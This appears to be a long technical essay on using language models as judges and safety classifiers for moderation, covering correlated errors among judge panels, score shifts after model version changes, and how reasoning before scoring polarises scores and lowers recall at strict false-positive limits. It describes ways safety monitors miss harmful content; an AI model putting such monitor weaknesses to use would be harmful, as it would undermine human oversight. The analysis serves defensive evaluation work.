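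Averaging the scores from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gave a Spearman correlation of 0.91 and a mean absolute error of 0.85. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro instead reduced the error to 0.82. Apollo chose and tested these combinations on the same data, so the gains on new trajectories would probably be smaller.

The best combinations all included models from more than one company, because models from the same company often made the same mistakes. Apollo measured each model's errors as the differences between its ratings and the reference. These errors had correlations of up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Mistakes in the reference would raise all these correlations, since every judge's error is measured against it, but they wouldn't explain the difference between families.

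If $k$ judges have errors with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of their mean is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}$$

For two judges with a correlation of 0.78, this variance is $0.89\sigma^2$, so the typical error falls by only 6%, compared with 29% if their errors were unrelated. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by $0.89\sigma^2$ gives 1.12, the number of independent judges that would do equally well.

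Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. On one dataset, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best single judge.

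*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten open-weight judges that compared pairs of answers, which made the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Neither model family nor prompt style alone explained the shared errors. Some methods give better judges more weight, and JudgeMoE also changes the weights for each item, but weighting can't recover information that none of the judges has. In Kohli's tests, weighted voting and a similar method closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

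These two studies used labels and preferences instead of ratings. Averaging ratings can help more when one judge tends to rate high and another low, as GPT-5.4 Nano and the Claude models did, but it doesn't help when all the judges lean in the same direction.

### What a threshold means after the judge changes

Which messages a threshold of 7 flags depends on the model, its version and the prompt, so the threshold doesn't mark a fixed level of harm. On Apollo's two examples, it would raise no alarms with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and two with GPT-5.5, one of them needless.

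Two judges with similar overall accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models mark answers to hard questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer supplied. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, but the share of errors that were wrong answers marked right differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. A moderation service that switched models could similarly get fewer false alarms but miss more harm, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

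Updates within one model family can shift scores just as much. In Sunkavalli's essay scoring, switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, while switching from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by only 19. Switching from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. An operator therefore can't assume that newer models are stricter, or that a small change in version number means a small change in scores.

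Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models rate the same machine-learning research proposals. Their paper, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguishes three kinds of change, each with its own remedy.

| What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning | GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 | Recalibrate |
| Order of the items | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore the items or keep the old judge |
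| Ability to tell items apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Changing from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 moved 33% of proposals across the threshold. Recalibrating on 48 proposals reduced this to 19%. Mistral Small 3.2's scores became useless, but it still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so a developer who read only the explanations could have missed the problem.

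For the three open-weight pairs (Qwen, Gemma and Mistral), switching to the new version changed between 37% and 59% of the top-rated 30% of proposals. Rerunning the same version also changed the list, but switching versions changed 12 to 35 percentage points more of it.

Even a well-calibrated replacement can be too inaccurate for use with a fixed threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human reference but failed under Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's bias with 100 human-scored essays reduced this share to 10%, but another 16% now passed under Nova Lite and failed under the reference. The remaining disagreements came mostly from errors specific to individual essays, along with any errors in the human scores.

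An operator can detect most changes by having the old and new versions rate the same fixed set of items. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change took about 100. For a risk score, the set should include many items near the threshold, where a small shift changes the most decisions. It is best to collect the old version's ratings in advance, since the provider may cut off access to it, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study.

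Without human labels, an operator can still choose a new threshold that flags the same share of traffic as before. This keeps the reviewers' workload steady and corrects for a new judge that simply scores higher or lower overall. But if the new judge ranks messages differently, reviewers will receive different messages, and only human labels can show whether more of them are harmful.

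## Why reasoning before scoring pushes scores to the extremes

A judge that reasons before it scores can give the same message a risk probability of 0.99 in one run and 0.01 in the next. Either score looks certain, and the uncertainty only becomes visible when somebody runs the judge again. Polarisation is the name for this crowding of scores at the two ends of the scale. The argument that reasoning causes it has four steps:

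1. The judge writes one reasoning text, and the program reads the score that follows it.
2. That text usually argues for one outcome.
3. The answer token depends heavily on the text just before it, so the judge nearly always gives the answer that the text has argued for.
4. The score therefore reflects how well the answer fits that text, and not how uncertain the judge was before it began to write.

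### Where the uncertainty goes

Let $x$ be the message, $r$ a reasoning text and $s$ the judge's answer. The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the texts the judge might write, each weighted by its probability:

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(s \mid x, r)$$

A single run draws one text $r$ and reports $p(s \mid x, r)$ for that text alone.

Suppose 60% of the reasoning texts a model could write support the label "harmful" for a message and lead to a probability of 0.99 for that label. The other 40% support "harmless" and lead to a probability of 0.01 for "harmful". The overall probability of "harmful" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, but each run produces a score of either 0.99 or 0.01.

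The law of total variance shows what has happened to the uncertainty. If "harmful" counts as 1 and "harmless" as 0, then

$$\underbrace{\text{Var}(s \mid x)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r[\text{Var}(s \mid x, r)]}_{\text{within one text}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_r(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x, r])}_{\text{between texts}}$$

In the example, the total of 0.240 is 0.010 within one text plus 0.230 between texts. About 96% of the uncertainty comes from which text the judge happens to write, and you can't see it from a single run.

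This also makes the ranking of messages less reliable. Suppose 90% of the texts for a second message argue "harmful", giving it an overall probability of 0.89. If the judge scores both messages once, the second gets the higher score 36% of the time, the same score 58% of the time and the lower score 6% of the time. Comparing the overall probabilities would rank the second message higher every time.

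The formula describes a judge that reasons before scoring. Direct scoring uses a different prompt and could give the first message a probability of 0.3 or 0.8. Reasoning can therefore change the average answer as well as hide the spread around it.

### Near-certain predictions about patients

The argument fits what Jang and colleagues found when they tested gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B on 3,228 intensive-care patients, again reading the risk of death from the models' token probabilities. The probability of the likelier answer was spread between 0.5 and 1 with direct scoring, but concentrated near 1 when the models reasoned first. With reasoning, gpt-oss-120b gave the likelier answer a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient.

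If those probabilities were accurate, gpt-oss-120b would make less than one mistake in 3,228 patients. A second test shows that its true error rate was about a thousand times higher. The researchers ran the model ten times for each patient and used the share of runs that predicted death as the risk. This gave a Brier score of 0.211. For a patient with outcome $y$ and share $p$, the proportion of wrong runs is $|p - y|$, which can't be smaller than its square. The average run was therefore wrong for at least 21.1% of patients, or about 680 people.

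Many of the reasoning texts ended with a verdict, such as "Therefore, this patient is likely to die", which almost determines the next token. Jang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to classify the last sentence of each text, and found a verdict in 71.7% of the texts from gpt-oss-120b and 44.1% of those from Qwen3-14B. But verdicts can't be the whole explanation, because 28% of gpt-oss-120b's texts ended without one and still led to probabilities of at least 0.9998.

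The evidence that the texts argue for only one side is more anecdotal. Jang and colleagues read the texts and printed two of the ten that gpt-oss-120b wrote about one patient. One predicts death because the patient still needs air with 40% to 50% oxygen after 44 hours. The other predicts survival because the patient came down quickly to about 40% oxygen. Both mention low albumin and falling platelets, but the first treats them as signs of failing organs and the second treats them as mild. Jang and colleagues describe each text as citing evidence for only one side, but the second mentions unfavourable signs and plays them down. The average risk over the ten runs was 0.9, so probably few of them predicted survival.

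### Removing the answer from the reasoning

If the preceding text causes the certainty, editing that text should reduce it. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this on models that answer questions about images. Their scores measured the model's confidence in its own answer, not risk. For 3,900 questions where Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning mentioned its final answer, they replaced every mention with a blank marker and recalculated the probability of the same answer.

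The table shows the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

| Text before the answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with as many random tokens blanked out | 0.210 |

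The answers were identical in the last three rows, so a change in accuracy can't explain the difference. Blanking out the answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality, which is strong evidence that the model was largely repeating what it had just written. The result was less clear on maths problems, where blanking out random tokens did serious damage, probably because it broke the calculation.

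Longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence, so length does not explain the extreme scores. As the reasoning on maths problems progressed, the probability of the final answer rose about as fast for wrong answers as for right ones. Chegini and colleagues saw the same rise in cases where safe text was wrongly flagged as unsafe.

Scores can crowd near 0 and 1 without ruining the ranking, as Gulati and Wunder's results showed. The ranking suffers when the remaining differences between scores depend on how firmly the reasoning text states its conclusion, and no calibration map can correct that.

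### Averaging over several runs

The formula suggests running the judge several times and averaging the scores. Welch and colleagues' results support this, because the model's uncertainty still showed up after reasoning as disagreement between runs. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the confidence. Reasoning lowered the ECE of this measure in all 16 combinations of model and test. For Qwen3-VL-8B on maths problems, it fell from 0.242 to 0.135, while the ECE of the token probability rose slightly, from 0.214 to 0.224.

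Averaging helped much less for the intensive-care patients. The table gives Jang and colleagues' results for ten runs per patient, including those for a second prompt discussed below. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all levels of recall. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.13 here.

| Model and prompt | AUROC | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score |
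|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, standard | 0.760 | 0.288 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b, two-sided | 0.755 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3-14B, standard | 0.693 | 0.190 | 0.583 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-14B, two-sided | 0.708 | 0.201 | 0.575 | 0.507 |

About 13% of the patients in this dataset died. Giving every patient a risk of 13% would produce a Brier score of about 0.11, better than any of the four averages. Using more than ten runs would hardly improve the Brier score, because random variation in a share of ten runs adds at most 0.025 to it.

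The rest of the error comes from a bias shared by all the runs, which averaging can't remove. By the same argument as before, Qwen3-14B's average run was wrong for at least 52% of patients. Missed deaths can account for at most 13 percentage points of that, so the average run wrongly predicted death for at least 39% of patients. The averaged scores rank patients better than chance, so a calibration map fitted on labelled cases could correct much of the bias.

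### Asking for both sides

The two-sided prompt in the table adds one instruction: "Weigh the evidence for survival and for in-hospital death, then decide." This lowered the calibration error by 13% for gpt-oss-120b but by only 1% for Qwen3-14B. The differences in AUROC are small enough that they could be due to chance. Jang and colleagues take the results as proof that one-sided reasoning is a systematic problem, but the Qwen3-14B results don't support so strong a claim. Because the instruction ends with "then decide", the model can still state a verdict just before the answer token.

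Their own method, TRIAGE, removes the verdict and separates the arguments. A model trained this way produces a score as follows:

1. It writes down the evidence for survival, without mentioning death.
2. It writes down the evidence for death, without mentioning survival.
3. It writes the heading "Final Decision", followed immediately by a 0 or a 1.
4. The program reads the probability of the 1 at that position.
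5. The program repeats the process with the two arguments in the opposite order and averages the two probabilities.

The first stage of training uses example arguments written by a stronger model. That model had to assume an outcome, cite only the measurements that supported it, and leave the argument blank if there were none. Each example contains the arguments for both outcomes, followed by the true outcome, so the model being trained can no longer predict the outcome from the side that the text argues for. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for scoring patients who died higher than patients who survived.

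The most informative comparison was between three ways of training the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, with only the first stage used for TRIAGE. The models again predicted whether intensive-care patients would die, this time using records from another dataset.

| Training | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.864 | 0.534 |
| One-sided reasoning, mean of ten runs | 0.838 | 0.431 |
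| Both sides, no verdict (TRIAGE) | 0.869 | 0.564 |

One-sided reasoning was worse than no reasoning, even with ten times as many runs. In its training examples the argument always supported the true outcome, so the model learned that the answer follows from the argument with certainty. At test time it has to choose an outcome before it writes anything, and everything it then writes supports that choice. TRIAGE's lead of 0.030 in AUPRC over direct answers is less certain, because results varied by about 0.02 between random data splits.

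Separating the arguments was not enough to produce good probabilities. Across five datasets, four on deaths and one on sepsis, the mean calibration error was 0.180 after the first stage and 0.038 after the second. Part of this drop probably came from a change in the mix of training cases rather than from reasoning. In the first stage, every training batch contained equal numbers of positive and negative cases, which trains the model to predict as if half of all patients die or develop sepsis. The second stage used proportions much closer to the real ones. Elkan's correction for a changed base rate might have given some of the same improvement without further training.

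The design of the reward also made little difference to calibration. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning reduced the error from 0.246 to 0.079 with the reward that compares patients, and to 0.087 with a simpler one that scores each patient alone.

TRIAGE is still the best evidence that a model can explain itself in writing and give graded scores. Two clinicians rated the helpfulness of explanations for 30 patients, and the two-sided ones averaged 4.55 out of 5, compared with 3.93 for the one-sided ones. But the method requires training on thousands of records with known outcomes, so a moderation service that only prompts a commercial model can't use it. It could ask the model to argue both sides without giving a verdict, but the experiments don't show how well that works without training.

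### Ratings on a nine-point scale

When the answer is yes or no, a model that puts almost all its probability on one answer gives a score near 0 or 1. When the answer is a rating, almost all the probability goes to one number, which can be anywhere on the scale. For example, a model might go from splitting its probability evenly between 4, 5 and 6 to putting almost all of it on 5.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this narrowing when language models rated chatbot answers from 1 to 9, either directly or after writing a short explanation. On RewardBench, explaining first reduced the typical spread of GPT-4o's ratings (the standard deviation of the rating implied by the token probabilities) from 0.82 points to 0.31. For Llama-3.1-8B, the spread fell from 0.81 to 0.48. Explaining first reduced the spread in all 12 comparisons, which also covered a second benchmark and prompts that showed two answers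 together.

Each judge wrote only its single most likely explanation, so these figures measure the spread of ratings for one explanation, not how much the ratings would have varied between explanations.

Direct scoring was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases when the program used the mean of the distribution and the judge scored answers one or two at a time. When judges rated RewardBench answers one at a time, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 6.6 to 10.6 points for the three smaller judges. On the safety pairs, leaving it out raised accuracy by 8 points for Llama and 11 for Prometheus, while GPT-4o and Mistral did slightly better with an explanation.

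Leaving out explanations raised RewardBench scores by an average of 6.5 points with the mean rating, but only 1.4 points with the most likely rating. The gap suggests that most of the harm from explanations came from losing the second and third most likely ratings, which the mean uses to separate close answers. If explanations had just led the judges to worse conclusions, the two gains should have been similar.

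The result reversed when judges had to name the better of two answers without scoring them. The table gives the accuracy of the mean in percent.

| Judge | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, direct | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7 | 48.8 | 75.4 | 33.4 |

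Without reasoning, Prometheus did worse than guessing. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a comparison is too hard for small judges to make in one step, so reasoning helps them more than the lost spread hurts. Rating the risk of a single message is more like the first task than this one, but some messages, such as one that hides a request in code, also require several steps of inference.

Reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's verdicts in MT-Bench comparisons from 85.9% to 87.3%, but the mean squared error of its scores also rose, from 0.101 to 0.136. The error calculation includes pairs on which people disagreed. For those pairs, the best prediction is somewhere in the middle, so a near-certain score is bound to be wrong.

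The study used one prompt for each task and four judges from 2023 and 2024. It did not average scores across several explanations, so it doesn't show whether reasoning with averaging would have beaten direct scoring.

### When sharper scores are right

Reasoning is supposed to reduce uncertainty, so a narrow distribution is not a fault in itself. Suppose a judge assigns a 60% probability that a message leaks a password, and then its reasoning shows from the context that the string is a placeholder in a tutorial. The probability should fall close to zero, and a judge that stayed at 60% would be worse.

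The scores in the earlier example could come from an excellent judge or a terrible one, and only evidence about which messages are harmful can show which. Suppose 59.8% of a large set of messages are harmful, and a judge scores 60% of the messages at 0.99 and the rest at 0.01. If 99% of the first group and 1% of the second are harmful, the Brier score is 0.010. If the scores are unrelated to which messages are harmful, it is 0.471. Scoring every message at the base rate would give 0.240.

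Repeated runs provide some of that evidence without labels. If one message gets 0.99 in 60% of runs and 0.01 in the other 40%, at least 40% of the runs gave an extreme score that was wrong. Agreement between runs is less conclusive because runs can share a bias, as when Qwen3-14B's leaning towards predicting death persisted across ten runs.

With labels, an operator can count how often near-certain scores are wrong, a test that gpt-oss-120b failed badly on the patient records. The operator can also check whether reasoning raises confidence more for right answers than for wrong ones. On Welch and colleagues' maths problems, reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%, so it resolved some real uncertainty. But the ranking quality of the token probabilities fell from 0.432 to 0.219, because confidence also rose on the remaining mistakes.

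He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a test that needs no labels. If a reasoner starts with a belief of 70%, new considerations should sometimes raise it and sometimes lower it, and the average change should be zero. Otherwise the reasoner could have predicted the change and made it at the start. They fit a line to many questions,

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

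where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief before a step of reasoning and $\Delta b$ is the change. A positive slope $\beta_1$ means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, whatever the question.

With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The subjects were forecasts of events, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers. For forecasts, the mean slope was 0.037 per step. At that rate, two beliefs that began 20 points apart would be about 29 points apart after ten steps. GPT-4o estimated the beliefs by reading the reasoning, which adds measurement error. But random error in the starting belief would push the slope below zero, so it can't explain the positive slopes.

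He et al. found that combinations with steeper slopes tended to have worse Brier scores in forecasting, but they found no such link for decisions on papers. A positive slope could be harmless if the starting beliefs were too cautious, because moving away from 50% would correct them. The forecasting results suggest that this was not the case.

Passing the test doesn't prove that sharper scores are justified either. A judge that starts at about 0.60 and then jumps to 0.99 in 60% of runs and to 0.01 in the rest has an average change of zero, even if it chooses between the two scores at random. To rule out both problems, an operator needs the test to detect reasoning that drifts towards the initial opinion and repeated runs to detect reasoning that settles on an extreme score arbitrarily.

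A model's training may also affect how strongly reasoning polarises its scores. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of answers to scientific questions, reports less polarisation for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 but not for gpt-oss and Magistral. It suggests that the first two models consider several options while reasoning, though it did not test this by changing their training. However, Qwen3-14B made near-certain predictions about the intensive-care patients, so a model's family is not a reliable guide to how polarised its scores will be.

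## Whether reasoning improves detection and rating

Reasoning can improve a judge by one measure and make it worse by another, even on the same messages. The table shows this for the safety classifier from the first section, a Llama-3-8B model that Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned. The figures are averages over nine test sets, and the scores come from token probabilities.

| Measure | Direct scoring | Reasoning first |
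|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Recall at 3% false positives | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 19.8% | 3.7% |

With reasoning, the classifier labels more texts correctly at a threshold of 0.5. But if false positives must stay at or below 1%, it catches nearly three times as much harmful text without reasoning. Other studies have tested how reasoning affects agreement with a severity scale and consistency between judgments.

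### Safety and hallucination detection

Chegini and colleagues compared the two modes on eleven models and two tasks. In the safety task, the judge labels a user's prompt or a model's response safe or unsafe. In hallucination detection, it decides whether a source text supports the answer to a question. To get direct scores from reasoning models, the researchers inserted an empty thinking section so that the model went straight to its label. The table shows some of the results. QwQ, K2-Think and DeepSeek-R1 (here a smaller model distilled from the original) are reasoning models, and the two Lynx models are Llama models fine-tuned for hallucination detection.

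| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | AUROC, direct | AUROC, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety* | | | | | | |
| Llama-3-8B, not tuned | 80.0% | 77.7% | 0.882 | 0.852 | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 0.879 | 0.882 | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 0.872 | 0.858 | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 0.889 | 0.881 | 39.8% | 16.1% |
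| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9% | 80.2% | 0.894 | 0.880 | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| *Hallucination* | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.7% | 83.8% | 0.889 | 0.906 | 51.0% | 32.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4% | 85.8% | 0.889 | 0.921 | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| K2-Think | 83.1% | 85.7% | 0.903 | 0.934 | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 85.0% | 0.888 | 0.917 | 51.3% | 35.0% |
| Lynx-8B | 71.9% | 83.0% | 0.843 | 0.876 | 46.5% | 35.4% |
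| Lynx-70B | 76.4% | 86.5% | 0.890 | 0.894 | 56.0% | 52.7% |

Reasoning lowered average recall at a 1% false positive rate in all 19 combinations of model and task. The paper's other main claim, that reasoning raises accuracy, holds in 16 of the 19, but the gains on safety were small. For the three reasoning models, the change in safety accuracy ranged from −1.7 to +0.7 percentage points.

Reasoning also affected overall ranking, measured by AUROC, differently on the two tasks. On hallucinations, it raised AUROC for seven of ten models, by up to 0.033. On safety, it lowered AUROC for seven of nine models, and the other two gained at most 0.003. Checking an answer against a source takes several steps, such as finding the relevant passage and comparing the details, so reasoning can help more there than in labeling a short message.

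In hallucination detection, the disadvantage of reasoning also disappears at a fairly low false positive rate. At a 3% false positive rate, QwQ's recall was 62.0% with reasoning and 61.6% without. In safety detection, its recall at a 5% false positive rate was still much lower with reasoning (40.2%) than without (59.1%).

### How many false alarms there are to remove

On CovidQA, one of the hallucination datasets, reasoning raised QwQ's recall at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues attribute this exception to QwQ's very low false positive rate at the default threshold, which was 2.4% with reasoning.

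A simple calculation shows why that rate matters so much. Suppose a judge has recall $R_0$ and false positive rate $F_0$ at the default threshold, and the scores of the flagged items are so polarised that they say nothing about which alarms are correct. To bring the false positive rate down to $\alpha$, the operator has to discard alarms more or less at random, which leaves a recall of

$$R(\alpha) = R_0\,\frac{\alpha}{F_0}$$

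For QwQ on CovidQA, with a default recall of 92.0%, the formula gives a recall of 38%. On PubMedQA, another hallucination dataset, QwQ had a similar default recall of 95.0% but a false positive rate of 27.6%, so the formula gives only 3%. The measured recalls were higher, at 70.6% and 23.6%, because the scores still contained some information. But recall was much lower on PubMedQA, as the formula predicts, and direct scoring did much better there, with a recall of 54.0%.

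Even on CovidQA, whether reasoning helps depends on the exact false positive limit. With the fine-tuned Lynx-8B, whose default false positive rate was 4.2%, reasoning lowered recall from 68.8% to 57.4% at a 1% false positive rate but raised it from 75.0% to 93.6% at 3%. An operator therefore needs to compare performance with and without reasoning at the false positive rate the service will use.

### Confidence in false alarms

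Reasoning can remove many false alarms and still make the remaining ones harder to filter out. In a breakdown of Llama-3-8B's safety verdicts, direct scoring wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others, which left 453. (The breakdown appears to be for the untuned model. Its overall accuracy fell with reasoning, so it must also have missed more unsafe texts.)

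Chegini and colleagues measured how certainty builds up during reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each token, adding the start of the answer and reading the probability of "Unsafe". For one harmless message, the probability rose from 9% at the beginning of the reasoning to 99% at the end. The average over all false alarms rose similarly for several models and for both tasks.

Part of that rise is a selection effect, because the researchers chose items that the model ended up flagging, so any that started below 50% had to rise above it. But selection doesn't explain why the averages ended near certainty, since a probability of 51% would have been enough for a false alarm. A threshold of 0.9 would remove a false alarm at 51% but not one at 99%.

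### Token-read scores and stated scores

The effect of reasoning reverses when the score is a number that the model writes. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ for a label and its confidence in that label from 0 to 100, then computed recall at a 1% false positive rate from either the label's token probabilities or the stated confidence.

| Score | Direct scoring | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Token-read | 30.6% | 16.8% |
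| Stated | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning probably affects the two kinds of score differently because direct token probabilities contain more detail to lose. They can separate a weak alarm from a strong one, but reasoning pushes both towards 1. Stated confidence already takes only a few values, so it loses little detail to polarisation, and any improvement in the labels can show up as better recall.

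Tied scores make this improvement abrupt. Suppose a judge gives its highest score to 40 of 100 harmful messages and 15 of 1,000 harmless ones. No threshold can separate these 55 messages, so flagging any of them means a false positive rate of at least 1.5%, and recall at a 1% false positive rate is zero. If reasoning corrects six of the 15 false alarms, the false positive rate falls to 0.9% and recall rises to 40%.

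The results for individual datasets fit this account. Stated scores had zero recall on five of the nine datasets without reasoning and on four with it. On XSTest, which tests whether models overreact to harmless requests that look dangerous, reasoning raised recall from zero to 42.3%. Over the whole range, stated and token-read scores ranked items similarly, with average Spearman correlations of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. The stated scores failed mainly at the top of the range, where a strict threshold is set.

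The prompt may have made the stated scores worse. It defined 0 as no confidence that the label is correct, but one of its sample answers was the label "Unsafe" with a confidence of 15. With only two labels, a model that has 15% confidence in "Unsafe" should answer "Safe". A clearer prompt might narrow the gap between stated and token-read scores.

Asking for a confidence number also changed the token-read scores. With the plain prompt, recall was 31.7% without reasoning and 8.1% with it. Adding the request for a number doubled recall with reasoning, to 16.8%, but hardly changed recall without reasoning. The drop from 31.7% to 8.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how much reasoning lowers recall under other prompts.

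### Averaging the modes and demanding certainty

One remedy is to score each item with and without reasoning and average the two scores. Suppose a harmful message and a harmless one both score 0.99 with reasoning, but score 0.80 and 0.40 without it. Their averages are 0.895 and 0.695, so a threshold can separate them. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ's recall at 1% false positives to 79.2%, higher than either method alone.

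Chegini and colleagues say the average consistently matches or beats the better mode, but their detailed results for ordinary models on safety are more mixed.

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, average | Recall at 1%, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning | Recall at 1%, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 67.2% | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 79.0% | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
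| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 81.8% | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 82.2% | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

The average recovers most of the lost recall and keeps most of the gain in accuracy. For an operator who cares only about recall at 1%, the average was at most 1.3 points better than direct scoring and sometimes worse, and it needs a second, slower run.

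The other remedy is to instruct the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it is at least, say, 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, this raised recall with reasoning at a 1% false positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so the instruction must have changed which messages scored highest, not just lowered all the scores. Direct scoring gained less from the instruction but still had better recall overall.

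### Guards trained without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues trained their safety classifier only on examples that contained reasoning, which may be why it was less accurate when it scored without reasoning. A fairer test would compare a model trained to reason with one trained to answer directly.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran this test with Llama-3.2-1B and the same training data, 127,465 conversations with labels and written reasoning. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned only the verdict. Na measured F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

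$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The average F1 score across harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, on a scale from 0 to 100. For T5, an older and smaller model, the scores were 72.97 with reasoning and 80.02 without, though Na considers this weaker evidence because T5 may have had trouble generating long texts. On this evidence, reasoning does not improve accuracy over a model trained to do the task without it.

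Na also measured recall at a 1% false positive rate. A reasoning guard reached 10.1%, while LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter model that outputs only labels, reached 44.8%. The gap is close to the one Chegini and colleagues found, but LeanGuard reads text in both directions and has a different architecture from the Llama guard, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

Na argues that the guard usually settles on its verdict before it reasons. Resampling the reasoning changed the final verdict for only 5.08% of inputs. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state gave about the same average probability of harm, 0.67, early in the reasoning and at the end. This seems to conflict with the climb from 9% to 99% that Chegini and colleagues found, but they followed false alarms and read the answer tokens, whereas Na averaged the classifier's output over inputs. An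 average can stay flat while the probability rises on some inputs and falls on others. A 5% change in verdicts also matters for a service that allows 1% false positives.

It is also unclear how much computation reasoning adds. Na estimates that it takes about 100 times as much as LeanGuard, using a formula that counts a full pass over the message for every token the guard writes. In practice, programs store earlier calculations and process only the new token. Reasoning still takes time because the guard writes its tokens one after another. *RealGuard* (2026) avoids most of this delay by replacing written reasoning with a few updates to the model's internal state. It was 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, an earlier reasoning guard, and its largest version had the highest mean F1 in the comparison, at 84.91. F1 is measured at a single threshold, so it doesn't show whether this kind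 of reasoning also polarises the scores.

### The case for reasoning

The strongest results in favour of reasoning come from judges that choose between two answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models, which can run with thinking on or off, on the four parts of RewardBench. The models saw each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, and the average computation it used relative to the plain direct prompt.

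| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| Direct, with a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
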